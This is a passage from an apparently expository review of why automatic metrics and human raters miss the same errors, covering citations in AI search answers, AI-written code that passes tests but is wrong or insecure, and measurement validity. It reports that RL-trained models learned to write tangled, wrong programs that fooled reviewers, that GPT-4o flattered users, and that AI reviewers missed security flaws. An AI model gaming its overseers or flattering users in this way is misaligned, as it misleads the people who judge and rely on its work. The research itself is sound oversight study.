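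The study has no automatic judge for comparison, so it shows the mistake only in human raters and leaves open whether a metric would share it. Miroyan and colleagues propose using the votes to train reward models, possibly combined with objective measures of whether citations support the claims. Without such measures, a reward model could learn to score irrelevant citations almost as highly as supporting ones.

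### Researchers who could open the sources

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, compared LLM judges with raters who had more expertise. They used votes from *SciArena* (2025), a platform where researchers ask questions about scientific literature and choose between two long answers with citations, both based on the same retrieved papers. After leaving out ties and answers without citations, they had 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited papers. Four LLM judges chose between the same answers without access to the papers. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

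Hou and colleagues separated the number of citations from their variety. They scored variety with this formula:

$$V = -\sum_{s} p_s \log_2 p_s$$

The sum covers every source s that the answer cites, and $p_s$ is the fraction of its citations that point to that source. An answer that cites four papers once each scores 2, and so does one that cites the same four papers twice each. If five of those eight citations go to one paper and one to each of the others, the score drops to 1.55.

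A regression then estimated by how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning changes when its lead on one feature grows by one standard deviation and the other measured features stay the same. Asterisks mark statistically significant effects.

| Judge | Variety of citations | Number of citations | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | +1.8* | −3.5* | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5* | −2.1* | +10.1* |
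| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2* | +1.4 | +11.1* |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2* | −0.4 | +9.4* |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0* | −12.8* | 0.0 |

The researchers preferred fewer but more varied citations. Their preference for variety was small, and its confidence interval starts just above zero. Their preference for fewer citations seems to conflict with Search Arena, where answers with more citations won more votes. But Hou and colleagues held variety constant, so their result mostly concerns answers that cite the same sources repeatedly. An answer that cites ten different pages instead of five has both more citations and more variety, and Search Arena did not separate the two.

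All four LLM judges preferred variety more strongly than the researchers did. The study can't show whether lack of access to the papers caused this difference, because every researcher had access and no LLM judge did, and the two groups also differed in expertise and in being people or models. The researchers' votes also don't show whether they opened the papers.

The judges may have been more consistent than the researchers. Votes from 102 people with different tastes contain more noise, which makes every estimated effect smaller. The judges also responded more strongly to content that the other answer lacked (9.2 to 18.0 points, against 4.2 for the researchers), and a reader can notice such content without the cited papers.

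Hou and colleagues repeated the analysis on ResearchQA, a much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhD-level training and could open the sources. The human preference for variety was 11.7 points, larger than Llama's 7.8 and Gemma's 8.8. The other two LLM judges had no significant preference. The finding that LLM judges prefer variety more strongly than humans do did not replicate on this dataset.

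ResearchQA also offers a better test of whether raters notice faulty citations. Its answers cite sources by number and list them at the end, but sometimes a number has no matching source or a listed source is never cited. An increase of one standard deviation in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points among the human raters, while none of the LLM judges penalized them significantly. The judges could see the mismatches in the answer itself, so lack of access to the sources can't explain why they missed them.

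The judges did react to some other faults. In another experiment, Hou and colleagues damaged the source list of one answer in each pair and left the text unchanged.

| Damage to the source list | Effect on the LLM judges |
|---|---|
| Future publication years, wrong past years or scrambled titles | All four preferred the answer less often, by 5.9 to 20.1 points |
| Web addresses swapped between titles | A drop of 2.0 to 4.0 points, significant for two judges |

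The judges penalized swapped addresses least, although these would send a reader to the wrong paper. Every judge also penalized wrong past years more than future years, although a future year is obviously impossible. So the judges responded to how the source list looked, but their penalties did not match how serious the faults were.

### Adding invented citations

Adding a false citation to an existing answer can show whether the citation itself changes a judge's verdict. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six LLM judges on 150 pairs of answers. They added an invented source to one answer in each pair and counted how often the judge's choice stayed the same. Because judges sometimes choose differently even when nothing has changed, they also had the judges repeat unaltered comparisons.

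| Judge | Same choice when repeated | Same choice after an invented citation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4% | 77.9% |

The invented citation had a large effect on ChatGPT and almost none on GPT-4 Turbo. Small gaps in the table mean little, because the repeated comparisons appear to come from a larger set of answers. Among the citation formats, invented web addresses changed the fewest verdicts, while invented books and quotations changed more. In some cases the judges' stated reason for preferring an answer was its citations. These models are old, and the effect may be larger or smaller in current ones.

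*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), by Guiming Hardy Chen's group, examined invented citations and rich formatting. Ye and colleagues report that this earlier study found fabricated citations could disrupt the accuracy of LLM judges.

Search Arena provides only weak evidence about formatting. In a side experiment, Chatbot Arena users compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search. For requests to edit or process text, they leaned toward the version without search, whose answers more often used lists and headings (74% versus 56%). Neither the preference nor the difference in formatting was statistically significant.

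*Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) reports that links and citations also significantly increased people's trust in AI search, even when they were incorrect or invented. The experiment was preregistered and used a large sample representative of the US population. Because it assigned the citations at random, it avoids the main weakness of Search Arena's correlations. But it measured trust, not choices between two answers, so its effect size can't be compared with the changed verdicts of the LLM judges.

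### How often the source fails to support the claim

Trusting citations without opening them would do little harm if nearly all of them were accurate. Two studies from 2026 measured how often citations fail, and their estimates differ widely because they counted different things.

| Study | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | The sentence distorts the cited page or has no basis in it | 30.6% of citations |
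| Walters and colleagues | The cited page contradicts the answer | 2.6% of answers from one model in its normal search mode |

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) put 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten search models from five companies. They downloaded the cited pages, had GPT-4o-mini score each citing sentence from 1 to 5 for how faithfully it reflected its source, and counted a score of 1 or 2 as a failure. On a sample of 200 citations, the automatic scores agreed well with the majority of three human annotators.

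Citation failure rates ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. Most citations had either full support or none. Claude Sonnet failed on only 13.1% of citations, but because it gave an average of 12.7 per answer, 62.9% of its answers contained at least one failure.

Citations to respectable-looking sources were not always accurate. Seo and colleagues also graded whether each type of source suited the question. A personal blog, for example, would fail for a medical question. GPT-5 chose unsuitable sources only 8.0% of the time, but 42.3% of its citations misrepresented the page. Claude Haiku chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time but misrepresented the page far less often. A rater who saw only the names of the cited sites would probably trust GPT-5's citations more.

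A correct answer can also have bad citations. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, so raters who compared only the conclusions would have seen no difference. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Google's and Perplexity's models cited marketing blogs, and 80% to 100% of those citations failed the check.

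The 30.6% may not apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose forums on subjects where expertise matters and companies have something to sell. They could evaluate only about 60% of the citations, partly because many sites blocked their downloads. They consider their rates conservative because the missing pages came mostly from forums, which they regard as more problematic. That argument works better for unsuitable sources than for misrepresented ones. An incomplete download could also make a supported claim look invented.

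Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, used a much narrower definition, under which a citation failed only if the cited page contradicted the answer, not if the page merely didn't mention the claim. People assigned or confirmed every failing label. The paper collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training, such as a footballer's club, so that a model relying on memory would give an outdated answer.

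GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, had a failed citation in 2.6% of its answers when it used its normal web search. Walters and colleagues also gave Luna and six open-weight configurations the same fixed search results, and the rates ranged from 1.0% to 9.4%. A model can have a low rate on this measure even if many of its citations support nothing.

The study also found that Luna, in its normal search mode, answered 53.6% of the time from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page. With the fixed results, answers had a failed citation 6.4% of the time when the model opened no pages, compared with 2.3% when it opened the page it cited. This comparison alone doesn't prove that reading prevented the failures, since models may skip reading on different kinds of questions. But when the researchers put the relevant page in the prompt for 50 sports claims,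 the number of outdated claims that Gemma 4 31B accepted fell from 14 to 0.

When an answer was outdated, opening its citation would usually have exposed the error. When the researchers asked an open question and requested a source, 27 of the 33 citations attached to outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of the 694 attached to current answers.

The check fails when the source is as outdated as the answer. In August 2026, Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had taken over. It had searched once, opened no page and cited an old article on PayPal's website. A rater who opened that article would probably have accepted the answer too.

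## Programs that pass the tests a reviewer would think of

A reviewer can run a program and compare its output with the correct output, which should make programs easier to judge than answers with citations. But nobody can try every input, so if the reviewer and the automatic tests try the same kinds of input, a program that fails only on other kinds will pass both.

### A reward that imitated the reviewers

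Wen and colleagues tested this in the programming half of their experiment. They took problems from APPS, a collection of algorithmic puzzles, and counted a program as correct only if it passed the puzzle's full test suite. In a pilot study, reviewers relied heavily on simple tests they wrote themselves, an average of 2.4 per program, and avoided complex inputs such as large numbers.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated the reviewers. They used it as the reward to train DeepSeek-Coder 7B, a small coding model, by reinforcement learning. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests in the suite, defined as the two that the model's programs had passed most often before training.

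They also compared the reward with reviewers' actual verdicts.

| Compared verdicts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One reviewer and another | 0.63 |
| Reviewers and the two easiest tests | 0.59 |
| Reviewers and the full test suite | 0.49 |

The two easy tests predicted a reviewer's verdict almost as well as another reviewer did, and better than the program's correctness did. A team that chose the metric that best agreed with reviewers would therefore have picked the two easy tests over the full suite.

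The three numbers also imply that the reward and the reviewers made some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, the program's correctness would have been the only link between them, and their correlation would have been

$$r_{\text{reward, reviewer}} = r_{\text{reward, correctness}} \times r_{\text{reviewer, correctness}}$$

The last term is 0.49 and the other can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed 0.49. The actual correlation was 0.59, so something else must have linked the reviewers' verdicts to the results of the two easiest tests. The extra agreement must come from wrong programs, which reviewers accepted more often when the programs passed those two tests. It can't come from correct programs that both the reviewers and the tests rejected, because a correct program passes every test in the suite, including those two.

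Wen and colleagues give no margin of error for these correlations, and the difference between 0.59 and 0.49 is modest. But 0.49 is a high estimate of the limit, because it assumes that two easy tests identify correct programs perfectly. If two reviewers had made independent mistakes, their correlation would have been 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24, far below the actual 0.63. A second reviewer would therefore often have missed the same faults as the first.

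### Reviewers approved more wrong programs

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged programs that the model wrote before and after training. The researchers had hired 20 people and dropped those who submitted verdicts that looked like ChatGPT's or rejected programs based on their own invalid tests. Reviewers could run the programs on any input they liked. When they were certain of a verdict, they earned $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong.

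| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' error rate | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 points, but the share of correct programs barely changed. The same calculation as for the question-answering half gives (14.3 + 14.4)/2, so reviewers accepted about 14 more wrong programs per 100 reviewed. These account for nearly all of the extra errors, so reviewers rejected correct programs about as often as before.

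The reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, so they had not become careless. Error rates rose for nine of the ten reviewers, but with so few people, the result only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.049). The reviewers also had some doubts, giving most of the additional wrong approvals with 75% confidence rather than 100%.

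The reviewers' tests and comments show how wrong programs got past them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test that a reviewer wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, even though the model had never seen them. One reviewer became certain that a program was correct after it passed four tests, but it passed only 26.8% of the full test suite.

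The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so reviewers who could not follow the logic had to rely on their tests. In one case, a reviewer spotted a missing condition in the original model's clearly organized program, which passed 58.1% of the full test suite, but accepted the trained model's tangled one, which passed 32.6%. The trained model also wrote fewer of the lines that reviewers check first, such as those that might read past the end of a list.

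When the researchers trained a model on the full test suite, it gave more correct results and the false positive rate rose much less, as with the answer key in the other half. They also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations. This probe did little better than guessing, although a similar one had detected deliberately sabotaged programs almost perfectly.

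The experiment shows more directly than most of the cases so far that a reward and human reviewers can miss the same errors, but this is partly because the researchers built the reward to have the reviewers' weakness. A developer with 34 tests would not normally train on only the easiest two, so the result is most relevant where the only tests are few and simple. However, the design did not guarantee that the programs would pass new tests that reviewers wrote on the spot.

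### A program that both checks would accept

Suppose the task is to find the smallest number of coins that add up to an amount, given the available coin values, which always include 1. A model writes this program:

```python
def fewest_coins(coins, amount):
    count = 0
    for coin in sorted(coins, reverse=True):
        count += amount // coin
        amount = amount % coin
    return count
```

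The program uses as many of the largest coin as will fit, then does the same with the next largest, and so on.

| Coin values | Amount | Program's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 5, 10, 25 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the program takes a 4, which leaves 2. A 3 no longer fits, so it adds two 1s and returns a count of 3. The correct count is 2, using two 3s.

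The program passes the two easiest tests in the suite if they use ordinary coins. A reviewer would probably try ordinary coins too, and might add an amount of zero to check for a crash. Reading the code may not reveal the error, because the program makes change the way a careful cashier does.

More tests of the same kind would not help either. With coins worth 1, 2 and 5, this method gives the right answer for every amount, so the program would pass any number of such tests. A single test with an unusual set of coins, such as 1, 3 and 4, can expose the fault.

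*Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar fault in a change that GPT-5.4 wrote for Django, a widely used web framework. The task was to make a database filter reject any value other than true or false. The model added a check that the value was in the list `(True, False)`, along with a test of its own. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the filter still accepted 1. A reviewer who tried the number 2 or a piece of text would have seen the check work, but the change failed the project's official test, which the model could not see.

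### Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests

In open-source projects, a programmer or an AI agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a common benchmark for coding agents, uses real problems from such projects but replaces the maintainer's decision with automated tests.

In results from March 2026, four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes to their projects. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know who had written each change, but they knew that it had passed the tests. They would have refused to merge about half of the changes, even after an adjustment for their own strictness.

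For the adjustment, the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Dividing a model's acceptance rate by 0.68 corrects for this, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The adjusted acceptance rates were on average about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

In most of these cases, the automatic signal was wrong and people caught the error, as with the unreadable summaries that had high ROUGE scores. But some of the rejected changes worked. The maintainers' reasons for rejection included poor style, damage to other code, and failure to fix the problem, and when they rejected changes from newer Claude models, the reason was more often style. Results were similar under a softer standard that passed any change at least 80% of the way to being acceptable.

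The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could have revised the change after feedback. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks. Nobody tested the accepted changes for remaining faults, so the comparison can't show how many faults both the maintainers and the tests missed.

Comparing a program with a correct version also helps people find what tests miss. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) compared AI-written commits with the human-written originals and traced how the AI's code handled inputs that trigger the bug. It describes commits that passed the project's test suite but fixed the bug in only some of the places where it occurred.

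When a code change leaves out required behavior, the omission is hard to see in a list of changed lines, which doesn't show the lines that should have changed too. Guo and colleagues examined 154 attempts by GPT-5.4. Of these, 101 failed the official tests, and 76 of those 101 left out required behavior. The researchers also had language models review the attempts. When Llama 3.1 8B saw only the changed lines, it accepted all nine omissions in a small sample. When given the official test results, two of the six reviewing models judged all 122 attempts in another sample correctly. The study did not test human reviewers, who may be better at noticing what is missing.

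### Merged changes that needed repairs

Faults that appear after a merge could reveal what both tests and reviewers missed. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed pull requests that popular projects merged between December 2024 and July 2025. They used a language model, whose judgments they checked against human labels, to find later changes that repaired a problem introduced by the original change. Within 30 days, 4.5% of the agents' merged changes needed such a repair. In projects that merged changes from both agents and people, the odds of a repair were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

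Reviewers would have had trouble predicting which changes would need repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared four characteristics visible at merge time, which barely differed between the changes that later needed repairs and those that did not. Within a single project, though, changes with more commits needed repairs more often.

Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, used overlapping data but looked for reversals instead of repairs, over 90 days.

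| Author of the merged change | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 11.4% |
| People | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed significantly from people. Codex did best here but had the highest repair rate of the five agents in the other study, at 5.5%. The results may differ because small faults lead to repairs and serious ones to reversals, or because the measures are rough. Kraishan identified reversals from the messages attached to later changes in the most heavily edited file, so some of the reversals may have undone other work.

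Neither study can establish that tests and reviewers missed the same fault, because a merge doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the change. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite an earlier finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. In those cases, a later repair may show only that the tests missed the fault.

### Security flaws in code that works

Security flaws are especially easy to miss because ordinary tests check what a program does for honest users, and a program can pass those tests while still letting an attacker in.

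Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built a benchmark of 186 features from real Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for whether the feature works and another for whether it is secure. The agents received a description of the feature, with only a general reminder to consider security. With the agent program SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote working code for 57.0% of the tasks, but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8%. This means 79.3% of its working solutions failed the security tests. Across all 12 combinations of model and agent program, this share ranged from about 59% to 86%, according to the published figures.

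In one example, Claude 4 Sonnet had to write Django's function for checking a password. A safe version takes about the same time whether or not the account has a usable password. The model's version returned immediately when there was no usable password. It gave the correct answer, so it passed the functional tests, but an attacker could time the responses to work out which usernames exist. A reviewer who tried a few right and wrong passwords would not have noticed the problem.

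The 79.3% figure doesn't apply to ordinary code, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that human programmers had once written insecurely and later repaired. People therefore make these mistakes too, and their flawed versions passed the same functional tests. In one follow-up test, the researchers told the agent which type of weakness to avoid, but the share of tasks with working and secure code rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

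*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports a lower rate on BaxBench, a benchmark of server programs, where attackers could exploit roughly half of the working programs.

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran seven agent programs on security tasks. In 1,030 runs, they confirmed 170 flawed solutions that had passed the functional checks. One task was to repair code that let users inject commands into the operating system. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous command. The tests used only harmless inputs, so the repair passed. Some of the agent programs included an AI reviewer, but the reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. All the runs used GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so the rate is weak evidence about current agents.

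Newer models do not necessarily write safer code. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro produced working code far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But on tasks that all the tested models could solve, 21.4% of its solutions were secure, compared with 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

In *SecProbe*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in 353 software projects and asked nine frontier models to find and repair them. The best result in September 2026 was 28.33%. This is a reason not to rely on a current agent to review code for security, although the researchers designed the tasks to be hard, and finding someone else's flaw is different from avoiding one's own.

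### What is known about human reviewers

None of these security benchmarks had people decide whether to accept the code. Evidence about human reviewers comes mainly from merged pull requests and a few experiments.

*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) scanned 675 such requests with Semgrep, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. Summing the paper's per-agent results, Semgrep found new problems in 51 of 354 merged requests (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%). Maintainers therefore seem to have merged flagged requests about as readily as unflagged ones.

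However, these alerts are not confirmed flaws, and the most common type concerned search patterns that can run slowly. Some maintainers may have seen the problem and judged it harmless, while others may have merged the change without reading it. Rabbi and colleagues also found that rejections often had other causes, such as inactivity or missing tests. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) found that the effect on security did not influence whether projects accepted "silent" pull requests from agents. But 98.53% of those requests left the number of vulnerabilities unchanged, so maintainers rarely had a reason to decide differently.

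Agents' code may also be no worse than people's on the problems a simple scanner can check for. Kraishan searched the added lines for eight kinds of warning sign, such as passwords written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's. Claude Code was the exception at 9.5%, but its pull requests were several times larger. This kind of scan can't detect a missing safeguard, like the one in the earlier password example.

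The best-known experiment with people is from 2022, when AI assistants suggested code but did not yet submit whole changes. Neil Perry's group gave 47 participants security-related programming tasks, with or without an AI assistant. Participants with the assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure, according to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). Another user study, by Sandoval's group, reached partly conflicting conclusions, according to Kraishan. Both studies tested people who were writing code themselves and who were, in a sense, reviewing the suggestions they accepted. Maintainers who review someone else's change may be more suspicious.

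A more recent experiment, described by Rahman and colleagues, did study reviewers. In 2026, Singh's group asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions, some of which were wrong. Labeling a revision as AI-written had no statistically supported effect. Developers accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was more complex, which fits Wen and colleagues' finding that tangled programs are harder to judge. The experiment tested wrong revisions in general, not security flaws.

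In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 students and 14 professionals pairs of AI-written repairs for real vulnerabilities that had all passed the relevant tests, and asked them to choose the better one and explain why. Participants favored repairs that seemed to preserve the original functions, made clear how they removed the flaw and looked easy to install. Some switched to the other repair when the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written it. But participants could not reject both repairs, and the study measured preferences, not how often people approve an insecure repair.

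Developers report being cautious with AI-written code. In Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, 43.9% would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts about it, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. They were also less likely to treat test coverage as sufficient evidence for AI-written changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that respondents were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation, even when automated checks had passed. Respondents were describing what they would do, and the large share of agents' pull requests with no recorded review suggests that developers are often less cautious in practice.

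The table shows which parts of a shared miss the main studies established.

| Study | Automatic tests passed | People accepted the code | Evidence that it was bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes, the two easiest | Yes | Full test suite |
| Zhao and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Security tests |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Not tested | Scans and manual review |
| Rabbi and colleagues | Not established | Merged, perhaps unread | Scanner alerts only |

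Only the experiment with algorithmic puzzles has all three, and it used a small model and ten students. For agents that work on real projects, good evidence shows that functional tests miss many security flaws, but most of the measured rates come from models of 2025 or earlier. Few studies have measured how often experienced reviewers miss those flaws too. Zhao and colleagues' benchmark already has the tasks and security tests needed to find out. Researchers would have to show maintainers a mix of secure solutions and working but insecure ones, and count how many of each they would merge.

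## Why the two signals make the same mistakes

The earlier cases come from different tasks, but in most of them the automatic signal and the raters had similar gaps in what they could check.

| Case | Available to the automatic signal | Available to raters | Available to neither | What exposed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded news summaries | Words shared with a reference | The summary, sometimes with the article | Nothing, if raters had the article | Fact matching with a length penalty, a disputed standard |
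| German-to-English translations worded like the reference | The output and the reference | The output and the reference | The source | Translators who had the source |
| Persuasive wrong answers about long passages | The argument | The argument, and three minutes with the passage | Most of the passage | An answer key |
| Flattering replies from GPT-4o | Offline tests that left out flattery | Replies during a small trial | Effects over time | Usage data and feedback after release |
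| Long answers that ignore their documents | Reference answers | The question and two answers | The retrieved documents | Swapping in random documents |
| Programs that work only on simple inputs | The two easiest tests | The code and a few tests of the reviewer's own | Results on complex inputs | The full test suite |
| Summaries made of fragments | Words shared with a reference | The summary, article and reference | Nothing | The raters themselves |

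The evidence is strongest for the persuasive answers and the programs, both from the experiments by Wen and colleagues, because only these cases combine a rising automatic score, approval by real raters and an independent check. Nobody has shown that the padded summaries were worse for readers. The answers written with random documents may have been as good as the others, so both signals missed the system's failure to use its sources but may not have missed a bad answer.

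The two signals disagreed in the last row and in other cases. Raters who had the article favored longer summaries, but ROUGE F1 did not. Maintainers would have refused about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests. ROUGE F1 penalizes extra words, which the raters did not do, and the maintainers had knowledge of the project that the tests did not include.

Automatic metrics and human raters are likely to miss the same errors when both lack the same evidence or reward the same easily noticed feature. This is also likely when developers train a metric on the human ratings, choose it because it agrees with them, or optimize a system until the only bad outputs left are those that both the metric and the raters accept.

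### Evidence that neither signal has

In the 2019 German-to-English competition, BLEU and the official raters both compared translations with a reference, without using the German source. If that reference is faulty, even a careful rater who sees nothing else will mark down a correct translation, as BLEU will.

A metric and human raters can both lack the evidence needed to recognize bad outputs and still make unrelated errors. If each independently accepts a random half of 1,000 bad outputs, they will both accept about 250 of the same ones by chance. Their errors will overlap more than this only if something leads both to favor the same outputs. A faulty reference can do this, and so can a feature that both use in place of the missing evidence, such as length or a confident tone.

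Giving raters the evidence helps only if they use it. The raters in the persuasion experiment had the whole passage but no time to read it. The raters who judged summaries in 2022 had the article, but they scored the systems almost the same way as they did without it.

### A cheap feature that both reward

A small model shows how misleading agreement can be. Let Q be an output's quality and L its length, unrelated to each other and each with a variance of 1. The metric M and the human rating R both depend on quality and length, and each has its own noise with a variance of 0.25:

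$$M = 0.5Q + L + e_M \qquad R = 0.5Q + L + e_R$$

Each score has a variance of 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5. The covariance of the two scores is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, because they share the quality and length terms but not the noise. The correlations are therefore

$$r_{M,R} = \frac{1.25}{1.5} = 0.83 \qquad r_{M,Q} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{1.5}} = 0.41$$

The metric and the ratings agree closely, but neither measures quality well. Length accounts for 80% of their covariance. Each correlates with quality at only 0.41, so if quality alone had linked them, their correlation with each other would have been 0.41 × 0.41, or 0.17.

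The same ratings would also mislead a team that was choosing between metrics.

| What the metric measures | Correlation with ratings | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| Half of quality, plus length and noise | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Length alone | 0.82 | 0 |
| Half of quality, plus noise | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Meta-evaluation would rank the best metric last and a word counter almost as high as the top-ranked metric. Something similar happened with the 2022 summaries, where word count agreed more closely than any metric in the comparison with the rankings from raters who had the article.

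If every output had the same length, the correlation between M and R would fall from 0.83 to 0.50, while each score's correlation with quality would rise from 0.41 to 0.71. Lower agreement can therefore accompany better measurement of quality. If length still varied, averaging the two scores would raise the correlation with quality only from 0.41 to 0.43, because averaging reduces the noise but not the effect of length.

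I chose these weights for illustration, and in practice length is rarely unrelated to quality, since longer summaries have room for more facts. If Q and L correlated at 0.3, the metric's correlation with quality would rise from 0.41 to 0.60, but its correlation with the ratings would rise only from 0.83 to 0.86. A team therefore can't tell which case it is in from the level of agreement alone.

Metrics and people may also weight the same feature differently. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had 151 people and three LLM judges rate how verbose 25 models were. The judges' average ratings correlated with the models' word counts at 0.87, while the people's ratings correlated at 0.44. But much of this gap may be noise in the human ratings, which had a reliability of only 0.31. The standard correction for that would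 raise the human correlation to about 0.79.

### Agreement that comes from the method

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) described this problem in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argued that a test score depends partly on the trait it is meant to measure and partly on the method of measuring it. Separating the two requires measuring several traits by several methods and comparing all the correlations. Two measures of the same trait should correlate more strongly than measures of different traits, even when those use the same method.

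They often found the reverse. In one study from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The word test was unreliable, which partly explains the low figure, but the children also seem to have rated their classmates on a general impression.

The 2022 summary ratings show a similar pattern. Workers' scores for how well a summary covered the article closely tracked workers' scores for how good it seemed without the article. The coverage scores did not track scores based on comparison with the reference, although both were supposed to measure content. This evidence is rough because there were only 12 systems, but it suggests that the rating method mattered more than the question.

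*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) recommends using Campbell and Fiske's table to check metrics for generated text. It warns that such methods can show only whether scores reflect an underlying quality, or how many qualities they reflect. They do not identify the quality, so a researcher could find a strong common factor and still not know that it was length.

The table can also miss a shortcut. Campbell and Fiske recognized that two methods may share irrelevant influences, which would raise all the correlations between them. They therefore advised checking how far the same-trait correlations rise above the rest. This check works when the shortcut affects every trait. But suppose length raises both the metric's and the raters' coverage scores and does not affect their accuracy scores. Only the correlation between the two coverage scores would rise, which would look like excellent evidence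 of validity.

### Metrics trained on the ratings

A learned metric picks up whatever predicts the ratings in its training data. If length were the only feature available to the metric in the model above, training would produce the word counter in the table. The reward models in the persuasion experiment could learn which arguments people found convincing, but without the passage they had little basis for learning which were true.

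Campbell and Fiske defined reliability as agreement between very similar methods, and validity as agreement between very different ones. A metric trained on crowd ratings is not a very different method from a crowd, so its agreement with new crowd ratings is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

A metric can make the same mistakes as the raters even if it was trained on other people's judgments. In the persuasion experiment, a general reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes also led to much higher false positive rates. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* adds that LLM judges may copy people's sensitivity to how a question is worded. Any such fault would spread as developers use the judges more widely and train models on their verdicts.

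Training a metric on human ratings can also remove errors. COMET, for example, overrated machine translations much less than BLEU did. The effect of training therefore depends on what the raters noticed and whether the metric has access to the evidence they used.

### Metrics chosen because they agree with the ratings

A metric can have the same weaknesses as the raters even if it was never trained on their ratings. In the programming experiment, for example, someone choosing a metric by its agreement with reviewers would have picked the two easiest tests over the full suite.

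*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether an LLM judge can replace human annotators. It acknowledges that shared errors limit every test that uses human labels as its standard. In a simulation where the humans and the LLM had the same bias, the paper's test still worked well, passing the worse model 2% of the time and the better one every time. However, simulated biases may be easier to handle than real ones.

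Translation research provides the best evidence that the choice of evaluation data affects which metric ranks highest. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* divided professionals' MQM penalties into those for adequacy errors, which distort the source's meaning, and those for fluency errors, which make the translation ungrammatical or unnatural. In five sets of WMT ratings from 2023 and 2024, the adequacy and fluency scores ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders. The total MQM score matched the adequacy ranking for 86% of those pairs.

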